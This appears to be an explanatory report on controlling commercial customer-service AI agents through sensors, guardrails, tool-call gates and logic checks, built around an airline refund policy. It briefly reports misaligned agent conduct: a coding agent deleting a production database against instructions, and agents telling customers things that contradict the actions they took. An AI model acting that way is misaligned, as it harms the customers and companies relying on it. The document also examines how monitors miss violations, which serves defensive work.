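# Sensors and rule-based guardrails as a way to control commercial AI agents

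## What a commercial agent does and what it means to control it

A commercial AI agent is a language model that a company connects to its own systems so that it can talk to customers and act on their accounts, for example to cancel a booking, issue a refund or change an address. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at the business-software company Salesforce, describe earlier chatbots as decision trees, in which designers lay out every path through the conversation in advance and a message that fits no path gets no proper answer. An agent works out the next step from what the customer has written so far, so it can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but this also means that nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

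Companies want both this flexibility and an agent that follows their policy, the written rules on what it may say and do. Many try to get both by placing sensors, which report the facts of an interaction, and guardrails, which check replies and actions against the rules, around the model. How much these can achieve depends on how an agent works.

### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes a policy for a simulated airline. Customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers may do so only if they bought travel insurance that covers their reason.

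Suppose a customer of this airline bought a basic economy ticket three days ago without insurance. Under the policy, the ticket is non-refundable. She asks the airline's agent to cancel it and refund her money, claiming an exception under the 24-hour rule because she booked last night. The agent then takes these steps.

1. The customer's message arrives.
2. Software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive. It contains the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, here including the policy), a description of each available tool, and the conversation so far.
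3. The model generates either a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool is a function that reads or changes data in another system, and a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for example `get_reservation_details` with a reservation number.
4. The software runs the call.
5. The result, here a booking record with the fare class, the time of purchase and the insurance status, goes into the context, and the model generates again. This time it may call `cancel_reservation`.
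6. Once the model generates a reply instead of a call, the software sends it to the customer and waits for her next message.

The middle steps can repeat many times; Yao and colleagues allowed up to 30 calls and replies per task. Commercial products add more steps. Kharrat and van Leuken describe Salesforce's version in twelve steps. A model first matches the message to a group of related actions, and scripted actions run before the main model receives the conversation. A final check compares the draft reply with the information and instructions used to write it.

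In this loop, the model never accesses the booking system directly. It generates text, and other software turns that text into an action. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an essay about coding agents, calls this software the harness and defines an agent as the model plus the harness. Any control that can stop a cancellation has to be in the harness or the booking system.

### Where control can enter

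The airline can act at five places. The first is the prompt, where it writes down the cancellation rule. The second is the sensors, which supply the state, meaning the facts about the interaction that a rule depends on: which customer has logged in, when she bought the ticket, and what the agent has already promised her. Some sensors are code that reads a record, and others are models that judge a piece of text.

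An output check examines a draft reply before the customer receives it, and could block a sentence that promises a refund. It can't prevent the cancellation if the tool has already run. A gate examines a tool call before it runs, so it could compare the time of purchase with the current time and block `cancel_reservation`. Both are guardrails, which operate outside the agent's reasoning and can stop or change what it produces.

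The last place is the tool. In *τ-bench*, the shop's exchange function returns an error if the order has not yet reached the customer. The airline's cancellation function does not check eligibility, and the policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent". Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a tool policy-permissive, because it runs any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. The danger is a silent violation, in which the tool cancels the booking without returning an error and the agent tells the customer that the cancellation is done. When Reddy and colleagues ran a small, cheap model (gpt-4o-mini) on a later version of the airline tasks, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

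The airline could also use cruder measures. It could take the cancellation tool away from the agent, which would prevent this refund but also every cancellation the policy allows. Or it could send each cancellation to an employee for approval. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, regard human approval as useful but point out that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review carefully, and that someone still has to write the rule for when an agent must ask.

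### Why a prompt enforces nothing

Writing the policy into the prompt has a large effect. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 a series of requests designed to draw out forbidden tool calls. Without the policy, forbidden calls ran in over 98% of these episodes; with the policy in the prompt, the share fell to between 13% and 15%. However, the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests, up from none. How much a prompt helps also depends on the model. When Yao and colleagues (2024) removed the airline policy from the prompt, gpt-4o's success rate dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. The success rate of the weaker gpt-3.5 dropped only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it had made little use of the policy.

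The remaining violations follow from how the loop works. The policy enters the context as text, next to the customer's message, and shifts the probabilities of what the model generates. If the model still generates a well-formed call to `cancel_reservation`, the software runs it without any component checking it against the policy. More generally, Kaptein and colleagues point out that a prompt makes a bad sequence of actions less likely but provides no mechanism to stop one.

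*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this practice "Pretty Please" policy enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The paper still accepts soft enforcement in some cases. A ban on flattering the customer, for example, is too vague to test exactly, so a method that usually works may be the best available. The cancellation rule, however, depends on a fare class, a purchase time and an insurance record, all of which code can check.

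Prompts remain tempting partly because managers can read them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that regulators can regulate the text of a prompt, but this does not guarantee the behaviour the text is meant to produce. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sets out three requirements for a company's rule. It has to reach the agent at the moment of decision, it has to hold when the user pushes back, and for consequential actions something other than the model has to be able to enforce it. A prompt delivers the rule to the agent but relies on the model to follow it.

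Better wording cannot fix every failure either. If the airline's customer gives a false time of booking, an agent that believes her can apply the 24-hour rule correctly and still cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. Reddy and colleagues note that the model in such a case knows the rule but is wrong about the state. They tested a task in which the user supplies false context to obtain a cancellation outside the policy, and without gates the agents got it right in at most one run out of sixteen.

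### Situational awareness

Researchers who study human operators call an accurate picture of the state "situation awareness." Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) models how people keep track of a changing situation while they make decisions in it. IEEE's introduction, *Situational Awareness*, gives her three levels as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future status.

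In the airline's case, perceiving means knowing that the customer bought a basic economy ticket three days ago without insurance and has not yet flown. Understanding means recognizing that no exception in the policy applies and that what the customer says contradicts the record. Projecting means anticipating that a cancellation call would succeed and trigger a refund within five to seven business days, and that a refusal will probably lead to an argument.

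For an agent, situational awareness is an up-to-date picture of the interaction that the harness builds from sensors. (AI-safety researchers use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of itself, for instance that it is a language model being tested.) Applying the term to software is an analogy with people, and it fits some facts better than others. A sensor made of code can read the purchase time exactly. But if the customer had claimed that someone promised her an exception by phone, the sensor could not check this unless that person had noted it in the booking record.

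Endsley's paper names attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can take in. A harness can keep a fact in a database indefinitely, but awareness in Endsley's sense only informs a decision. An agent may have the true purchase time in its context and cancel the ticket anyway.

### Three meanings of reliable control

A company that asks for reliable control may mean prevention, a correct outcome, or consistency. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

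Prevention means that a forbidden action never runs. Reddy and colleagues claim only this for their gates, since blocking a call doesn't guarantee that the task ends well. In one of their airline tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal, never found a permitted way forward, and failed all five attempts.

A correct outcome means that the task ends as it should. For the airline, the reservation stays as it is and the customer learns why. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may announce "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues score their tasks on this principle by comparing the final database with the single correct final state and checking that the replies contained any information the customer needed. They concede that an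 agent can pass despite breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without first asking for the explicit confirmation that the policy demands.

Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way every time. Kharrat and van Leuken define reliability this way, as the same result for the same input, and add that language models do not naturally work like that. A model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, and customers phrase the same request differently. An agent can also be consistently wrong, for example by cancelling every non-refundable ticket on request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness under unusual conditions, predictability of failure, and the severity of the consequences. A more capable agent is not automatically more reliable, according to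 the paper.

### Misses, false blocks and pass^k

A check can fail in two ways. A miss is a violation that the check lets through, such as the cancellation of the three-day-old ticket. A false block is a permitted reply or action that the check stops, such as the cancellation for a customer who did book last night. Reddy and colleagues count a rejected call as a false block if the reference solution to the task includes that call.

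Guardrails that miss fewer violations often block more harmless actions. Shang and colleagues had several models judge the same set of proposed tool calls. PolicyGuard-4B, a small model specialised for this work, let a violation through in about 33% of the violating episodes and wrongly blocked about 3% of the harmless ones. Phi-4, a general-purpose model working from instructions, missed 15% and wrongly blocked 28%.

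Half of the test episodes contained violations, but most airline customers presumably ask for things the rules allow. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations involve a forbidden request and the error rates stay the same. PolicyGuard-4B would then miss 33 violations and wrongly block about 280 valid requests, while Phi-4 would miss 15 and wrongly block about 2,800. Using Phi-4 would prevent 18 more violations but turn away about 2,500 more customers with valid requests.

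Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, a measure of the agent as a whole that combines correctness with consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts. Programmers often use pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which makes sense when they can test several drafts and keep the one that works. A customer can't do this, because they have one conversation with the agent and bear its result.

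To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, computes

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and averages the result over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain nothing but successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 2, it comes to 28/45, or about 62%. Squaring the success rate of 80% would give 64%. That shortcut overstates the result on average, because it allows the same successful trial to count twice.

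High success rates shrink quickly under this measure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of about 59% (0.9^5). In Anthropic's example, a 75% success rate falls to about 42% over three trials.

That calculation assumes the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^5 is still 90%, and its operator can find the failing task and hand it to a person. Real agents fall between these two cases. The gpt-4o-mini agent that Reddy and colleagues tested without gates succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts and had a pass^5 of 8.0%. If every task had carried the same 29.6% chance, pass^5 would have been about 0.2%. The agent succeeded five times out of five on four of the fifty tasks, and its results on many of the others varied from run to run.

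Pass^k weights all failures equally. Refusing a valid cancellation lowers the score as much as refunding a non-refundable ticket, though the airline may care far more about one error than the other.

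## How sensors track the state of an interaction

A check on the airline's cancellations can apply its rule correctly only if every fact the rule depends on is available and accurate. A deterministic sensor gets these facts with code that reads or computes a value, while a model-based sensor uses a language model or a smaller trained classifier to judge a piece of text.

### Readings taken by code

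Much of the data a refund rule needs is already in the company's systems. The login system identifies the customer, and the booking database stores her fare class and insurance status. The harness runs every tool call, so it can log the calls and check whether the agent has already refunded this booking. It can also subtract the purchase time from the current time to get the booking's age in hours. A running total of goodwill credit lets the company cap it at, say, $200 per customer per month.

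These readings take little time, and the same record always gives the same reading. But a developer has to choose what to compare, and the resulting check can miss other errors. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, used a rule-based check for messages that announced a completed action that had not taken place. It found them in only 0.1% of episodes. Among the agents' rule violations, it was more common for an agent to take an action that its message contradicted. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the permitted period and then told the customer that the period had expired. In one set-up, where the model wrote its list of actions and its message in a single reply, 41.3% of the violations came with such a contradiction. In some of these messages, the model corrected a date calculation halfway through, after it had already put the withdrawal on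 the action list.

### Readings made by a model

Other facts exist only in the wording of a message. A customer who writes "what happens if I cancel?" may want to cancel or only to know the fee. Companies use models to classify messages by intent, topic or mood, and to find personal data. Code can recognise a card number by its format, but health information such as "I can't fly, my chemo starts Monday" has no fixed format.

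Another kind of model-based sensor checks whether the source documents support a reply. A simple version compares the reply's words with those of the sources, but it misses fabrications that paraphrase them. Other methods generate several answers and compare them, which takes time. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a method that falls between these. It runs the sources, the question and the reply through a separate language model once, without generating any text. It then averages the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over the reply, and a simple statistical classifier turns the average into a score.

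The separate model can score replies from any agent, including one built on a model whose internals the company can't access. Asking the separate model directly whether the sources supported the reply lowered AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad reply above a random good one, by at least 0.166 in each of the four models tested.

### Guides and sensors

Böckeler's essay *Harness engineering for coding agent users* classifies controls by timing and by method. Guides steer an agent before it acts, while sensors observe what it did and help it correct itself. Either kind can be computational or inferential. Computational controls are run by ordinary code in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Inferential controls use a model and are slower, more expensive and less predictable. For example, a written coding convention is an inferential guide, and an automated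 test of a program's structure is a computational sensor. She argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, and that a team with only guides never finds out whether they worked.

Böckeler wrote about coding agents, so her framework needs some adjustment for customer service. A coding agent can fix a faulty function after a test fails and before anyone uses it, but a refund or a promise reaches the customer at once. The airline therefore needs many of its sensor readings before the agent acts. Here, "sensor" means any component that reports part of the state of the interaction, whenever it runs.

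Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes the purpose of such a harness as giving the developer situational awareness through a dashboard of red and green sensors. No employee is usually watching a customer conversation, so the harness there has to use the readings itself.

### An observer beside the conversation

LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* gives working code for a model-based sensor that runs during a phone call, using a ride-hailing company's support line as the example.

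1. The caller speaks, and speech recognition adds her words to the chat history.
2. The new entry triggers the observer, a piece of code that stores the text. It ignores the agent's own replies.
3. The agent's model, the fast gpt-4.1-mini, starts on its reply. In parallel, the observer sends the caller's last ten turns to a more capable model, gpt-4.1.
4. This second model returns a form with a yes or no for each of five categories: safety emergency, threatening language, discrimination report, fraud attempt and harassment report.
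5. For each yes, the observer copies the agent's context, adds an instruction marked as a policy alert, and puts the new version in place. In an emergency, the instruction directs the agent to call `escalate_to_safety_team` immediately.
6. The agent's model receives the instruction on its next turn.

This can delay the agent's response to what the second model detects. Suppose a caller reports that her driver won't let her out of the car. The agent asks for her trip number after one second. The second model finishes after three seconds, and the observer then adds the emergency instruction. The design doesn't make the agent speak again at that point, so the agent acts on the instruction only after the caller's next turn. If the second model hasn't finished by the end of that turn, the agent sends another reply without the instruction.

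LiveKit presents not waiting for the second model's analysis as an advantage, and on the phone it is one, because waiting would pause the conversation. The design works for detecting a change of tone or a late escalation, but it can't stop a refund that the agent issues in its first reply.

The code has other gaps. The observer adds each type of instruction at most once per call, so an agent that ignores it gets no reminder. If the form comes back in a format that the code can't read, the observer logs a warning and adds no instruction. The observer sends the second model only the caller's words, so the model can receive "yes, do that" without the question it answers. An agent can also make a false promise to a polite caller, although LiveKit's guide says that agent replies need no policy monitoring. To catch false promises, a supervisor model must also read the agent's replies and be able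 to correct them.

### From readings to a stored state

Most agents keep sensor readings only as text in the context, so the model has to find the current facts again at every turn, which gets harder as a conversation goes on. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues with a vague opening request and two follow-ups that depended on what came before. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues, and every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request.

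Older dialogue systems used dialogue-state tracking. Designers defined a table of slots, such as destination and travel date, and a tracker filled in or replaced the values after each customer turn. If a customer asked for Friday and then switched to Saturday, the tracker overwrote the travel date. Each fact was stored in one slot with one current value, which a rule could read.

*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed table does not suit tool-using agents, because customers bring up things no designer listed and make requests that depend on each other. Trackers also make mistakes. *GEM* (2026) reports 65.19% joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is right, on MultiWOZ 2.2, a standard collection of booking dialogues. The best approach in its comparison that used only a language model reached 38.43%.

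Without such a table, old values continue to influence the model. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined the activations of eight open models after a user had changed a value. The old and new values both remained readable and continued to affect what the model did. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the mention of the new one. In the airline example, the agent could book the customer on the Friday flight.

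Dokme and Heck had five models write out the full state before each database query, without giving them examples. This corrected about 21% of the wrong queries but broke about half of the right ones. They did better with a small controller that uses the model's activations to detect which slots are active and otherwise leaves the query alone. It corrected 40% of the wrong queries and broke fewer than 4% of the right ones. A company that rents its model through an API usually can't use this method because it can't read the activations. Even with queries built from the true state, the agents completed only 42.3% of tasks, against 27.2% unaided.

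*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses code instead of the model to record the state of an interaction. The code stores the result of every successful read call in a ledger under a fixed address, such as `reservations.SI5UKW`. The ledger excludes what the customer says and what the agent claims to have done. Even after a successful change, the agent has to read the record again before the ledger shows the new state, a rule called "observe-not-assume". Before each reply, the code adds the whole ledger to the prompt.

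In one airline run, a customer demanded a refund for a basic economy ticket. The ledger showed the fare class, the booking date and that the customer had no insurance, but the agent still tried to cancel the booking. A gate that read the same ledger blocked the cancellation.

The ledger and the gates together raised the success rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, from 69% to 74% on airline tasks and from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail tasks. Its success rate on telecom tasks fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and two other models also did worse on these tasks in single attempts. In almost all the telecom failures, the agent had left out a required action, so outdated readings are probably not the main cause, although stored readings can go out of date when customers change settings themselves. On telehealth tasks, success rates rose by 7.5 to 10 points in three models. Uddin and colleagues used no gate on these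 tasks, so any gain must come from the ledger alone, but there were only 20 tasks.

### How forcefully to use the state

A harness can show the agent the state, tell it what the state implies for the current request, or block actions that conflict with it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared these options in simulated purchasing projects of 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else. The table gives the success rates for projects with ten steps.

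| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction for each request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Showing the agent the state helped least. In one episode, the agent noted in its reply that the checklist marked a step as done, then booked it again. *StateWise* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing the state and following it. After training, a model could write out the exact list of a user's current constraints in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of dialogue. But on unfamiliar kinds, it went back to withdrawn constraints in 24.6% of cases, up from 13.0% before training.

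Using the state more forcefully also makes errors in it more harmful. When the researchers corrupted the gate's records, an average of 0.8 errors per episode cut success from 98% to 72%, and 6.5 errors cut it to 6%. When they had another model reword the user's requests, the component that matches requests to steps went from being right in every turn to almost 98% of turns, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. With instructions alone, success fell from 92% to 58% because the agent obeyed wrong instructions. The agents that saw only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

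The differences were smaller on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 39% of attempts without added state, 52% with the state shown, 49% with a notice it could override, and 54% with a gate. The smaller model rarely attempted a forbidden change, and the gate made no difference to its results. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text that a task was due, showing the record worked best. Enforcing a model's judgement on that benchmark lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, below its score with the conversation alone.

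This suggests that the airline should enforce rules based on fare class and purchase time, which code reads from a record. It also suggests that the airline should show the agent a model's guess about what the customer wants, but not enforce rules based on that guess.

### Error rates of current detectors

Model-based sensors make mistakes, which limits how far a company can trust them. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations of company guidelines in simulated service conversations and asked models to find them. In the airline conversations, GPT-5 flagged 81% of the violations, GPT-4o 51% and GPT-4o-mini 20%. GPT-5 got every turn right, including which guideline applied, in 47% of these conversations. The researchers kept only violations that another model had failed to notice, so everyday violations are probably easier to catch.

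Models can also flag far too many cases. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge's flags with hand labels by two of the paper's authors, who found violations in 42 of 207 cases. The judge flagged 159 cases, which included 38 of the 42 violations and 121 false alarms.

Sensors that check whether an agent's statements are supported by its sources do well mainly on easy tests. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of problems caught with the share of alarms that are real. All five scored above 0.8 on the older test set HaluEval but below 0.7 on more realistic sets, where the errors arose naturally. On one of these sets, scores dropped by a further 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, only about two pages of a policy manual.

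Some reported figures are much higher. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an agent that talks to distressed customers and routes them to the right help, reports an accuracy above 95% for its detector of made-up content. But accuracy also counts the harmless replies that the detector correctly leaves alone, so if only one reply in 1,000 is bad, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

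### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 1 turn in 1,000 violates policy, and a sensor flags 95% of violations but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns. Out of 100,000 turns, it flags 95 of the 100 violations and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless turns. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged turns, or about 1 in 22, are violations.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

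where p is the share of turns that violate policy, r the share of violations the sensor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. When p is small, f matters most. A sensor that caught every violation would still give about 1 real alarm in 21, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real.

Published tests can hide this effect because they often contain many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on airline and retail runs, 87% of which failed, and 97% to 99% of the alarms were correct. The paper calculates that at more normal failure rates, far fewer of one detector's alarms would be correct: a quarter if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

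Whether 21 false alarms for each real one are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Adding a reminder to the agent's context costs little, but handing the conversation to an employee costs far more and would happen often. If errors on different turns are independent, a harmless conversation of ten turns has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A company could send each alarm to a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, that would leave about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones. However, two language models may well misclassify the same sentence.

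Böckeler asks whether a sensor that raises no alarms indicates high quality or poor detection. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case of poor detection in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass-or-fail check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

In a later set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for these problems. The pass-or-fail check used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, so the judge's scores didn't affect the result.

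### What sensors can't report

Some errors come from a source that is wrong. Sivasamy, in *Agentic AI needs guardrails before it needs more intelligence*, describes a system at a large US bank that began to give wrong answers a few weeks after launch. Someone had updated a policy document, but nobody had refreshed the copy that the system searched. A sensor that checks answers against their sources would have passed these answers, because they matched the outdated copy. A simpler sensor could have caught the problem by comparing the copy's date with the current policy's date. Sivasamy recommends recording which version of a document each action relied on.

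Customer records sometimes go out of date within one conversation. The airline may cancel a flight minutes after the agent has read the booking. The passenger then has a right to a refund, but the stored state doesn't show it. The harness can read the record again just before it applies a rule, though this requires one more call.

Customers' claims are harder to verify. The booking record shows whether an economy passenger has insurance, but the agent has only her word for the reason the insurance has to cover. A model can classify "I have the flu" as a health reason, but that doesn't show she is ill. The airline can ask for a doctor's note, accept some false claims as a cost of business, or leave the decision to an employee. In each case, the harness should store her statement as a claim, separate from facts from records. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking* makes a related distinction between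 facts from tools and judgements about the task.

Other facts are in systems that the agent can't read. A travel agency may have sold the ticket, or the flight's status may be in an operations database. The stored state then has an empty field, and the developer has to decide what it means. Uddin and colleagues' gate requests more evidence if a rule explicitly requires it, and otherwise doesn't count a missing fact as a violation. An airline that treats an unknown flight status as "not cancelled" will refuse refunds to some passengers who are entitled to them, while treating it as "cancelled" will mean paying some who aren't. An employee with access to the operations database can look up the status.

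## How policies are checked against what the agent says

The airline's rule for basic economy tickets is a good test of output checks. After the first 24 hours, these tickets are refundable only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the passenger's insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

### One rule, three kinds of check

The first three drafts in the table are for the customer who bought her ticket three days ago without insurance. The fourth is for another passenger, who did book last night. The verdicts are those expected from a competent check of each kind, not test results.

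| Draft reply | Under the policy | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Judge with the booking record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've approved a full refund." | Forbidden | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| "I'm sorry, this ticket doesn't qualify for a refund." | Permitted | Blocks (wrong) | Passes | Passes |
| "The money will be back on your card by Friday." | Forbidden | Passes (wrong) | Blocks | Blocks |
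| "You booked last night, so you'll get a full refund." | Permitted | Blocks (wrong) | Blocks (wrong) | Passes |

A keyword rule can block every draft reply that contains "refund", including one that refuses a refund. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text. A developer could refine it to block "refund" only when "approved" or "get" comes before it. This would allow some refusals, but it would still block "you can't get a refund". No list of phrases covers every way of promising money. Patterns work better on text with a fixed format. One example from Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, is a rule that blocks any reply containing three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, the format of a US social security number.

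To build the classifier, a developer labels many replies by whether they promise money back and trains a small model on them. The classifier recognises the promise about the card even without the word "refund". But it reads only the reply, so it wrongly blocks the fourth draft, which is allowed for that customer but would be forbidden for the one with the three-day-old ticket. Mazza and Levi (2026) note in *SCOPE* that small trained models can match far larger ones on a single narrow rule but lose accuracy when a policy combines several conditions.

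The judge is a second language model that receives the policy, the booking record, the conversation and the draft. It can get all four right only because it has the booking record. Without the record, it would have to rely on the customer's statement of when she booked. The judge also adds a model call to every reply, and its verdict can change from one run to the next. Mazza and Levi gave two strong models the same inputs five times. At least one answer changed on 37% of the inputs for gpt-5.5 and 26% for gemini-3.1-pro. The task was to work out which tiles on a financial dashboard a user meant. Each input required several decisions, so a yes-or-no verdict on a refund would probably vary less.

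### Dividing the rule between a model and code

A cheaper method, which doesn't need a large model, splits the check between the classifier and code. The classifier only detects whether the draft promises money. Code reads the fare class, purchase time and insurance status from the booking record, and blocks the draft if it promises money the booking doesn't qualify for. This method also gives the right result on all four drafts.

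Mazza and Levi, of the company Plurai, automate this division. Their system first gives a small model the whole policy as one question. Where the small model makes mistakes, a stronger one (Claude Opus 4.8) rewords or splits the question and moves counting and look-ups into code. It also writes new test cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy. The finished program needs only the small model and the code.

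One task used a customer-support rule under which the agent should hand over a conversation if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, in whatever words. With the whole rule in one prompt, gpt-5.4-nano judged 56% of the dialogues correctly, compared with 82% when the rule was compiled into a program. A rival method, AFlow, reached 86%, although its prompts could ask the model to reason before answering. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% when running the programs built for gpt-5.4-nano, about the same as gpt-5.5 reasoning at length over the whole rule (89%). The programs were also more consistent, with two models changing their answers on only 5% to 7% of inputs in the dashboard task. However, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the added test cases, so its misreadings of the policy can carry over into a program.

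Some rules can't be divided this way because nobody has said exactly what they require. *interwhen* (2026), which presents a method for turning policies into checking code, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of rules that are especially hard to check. For these rules, as with the ban on flattery, a judge's opinion may be the best check available.

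### Programmable rails

A company with several checks needs a way to specify when each one runs. The chip maker NVIDIA released an open-source toolkit for this in 2023. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sits between the user and the model and applies rules, called rails, that developers write in a language named Colang.

1. The developer writes a few sample messages with the meaning "ask for refund" and a flow for what should follow, for example "look up booking, then explain refund rules".
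2. A customer writes "can I have my money back?" The toolkit finds the most similar samples and puts them into a prompt.
3. From this prompt, the model generates a short label for the message, here "ask for refund".
4. If the label matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. If no flow matches, the model invents a next step, using similar flows as a guide.
5. The model writes the reply for that step, and the output rails check it.

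The developer sets the flow in advance, but it starts only if the model labels the message correctly. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise states that the toolkit's effectiveness depends on the search that finds samples similar to the message. Rebedea and colleagues found that the toolkit needed at least three samples per meaning to work well.

Most of the original output rails were prompts to a language model. A fact-checking rail tested whether the source text supported the reply, and was right about 80% of the time on an equal mix of correct answers and subtly altered ones. Moderation rails checked whether the user's request and the model's reply were acceptable. With gpt-3.5-turbo, using both moderation rails raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to close to 99%. The two rails also blocked 2% of helpful requests.

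The current toolkit covers more of the agent loop. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists rails for the customer's message, the documents the agent retrieves, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the final reply. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24, a rail can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text. Developers can give each model-based check its own prompt and model, and these checks run in order until one blocks the text. A newer optional engine, introduced in version 0.21, runs checks such as content safety and topic control in parallel.

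Version 0.24 also changed what the newer engine does when a check breaks. If an output rail fails while a reply is streaming, the engine now blocks the reply. A safety verdict that the code can't read now produces an error instead of counting as a pass. A company that runs such a toolkit needs to know how it handles broken checks, because one that passes everything raises no alarm.

### Translating a policy into logic

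Classifiers and judges estimate whether a reply follows the policy. Automated Reasoning checks, a service sold by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), tries to prove that the reply follows the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by the team behind the service (An, Bayless and colleagues), explains the method.

First, a language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. For the airline, the variables could include `fareClass`, `hoursSinceBooking`, `airlineCancelled`, `insuranceCoversReason` and `refundEligible`. One rule would make `refundEligible` false if the fare is basic economy, more than 24 hours have passed since booking, and both `airlineCancelled` and `insuranceCoversReason` are false. Employees can read the rules in structured English, test them with questions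 and correct them.

During a conversation, three language models separately translate the question and the draft reply into premises, the facts the reply assumes, and a conclusion. If a basic economy passenger asks about a refund and the draft is "You booked three days ago, so you can still get one", the premises are the fare class and 72 hours since booking, and the conclusion is `refundEligible`. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree, or the result is "translation ambiguous". The solver then tests the conclusion. With M for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the main results are:

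- Valid: M and P together imply C.
- Invalid: M and P together imply that C is false.
- Satisfiable: M and P imply neither, so C may be true or false.
- Impossible: P contradicts M.

The draft above is satisfiable because the airline may have cancelled the flight. If the customer had also written that the flight was going ahead and that she had no insurance, the draft would be invalid.

A logic solver helps most when several conditions interact. In one example from An and colleagues, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether she can afford a park ticket in the low season, and a chatbot tells her she can't. Two Claude models accepted that answer. The solver found that she could pay $35.34 by buying discounted credits, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

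### How accurate the logical check is

An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 questions with answers, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answers were correct in 1,131 of these and wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify in the other 558. The system used its own translations of the policies, which no human had corrected.

| Check | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
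|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 (15%) |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 | 366 (32%) |
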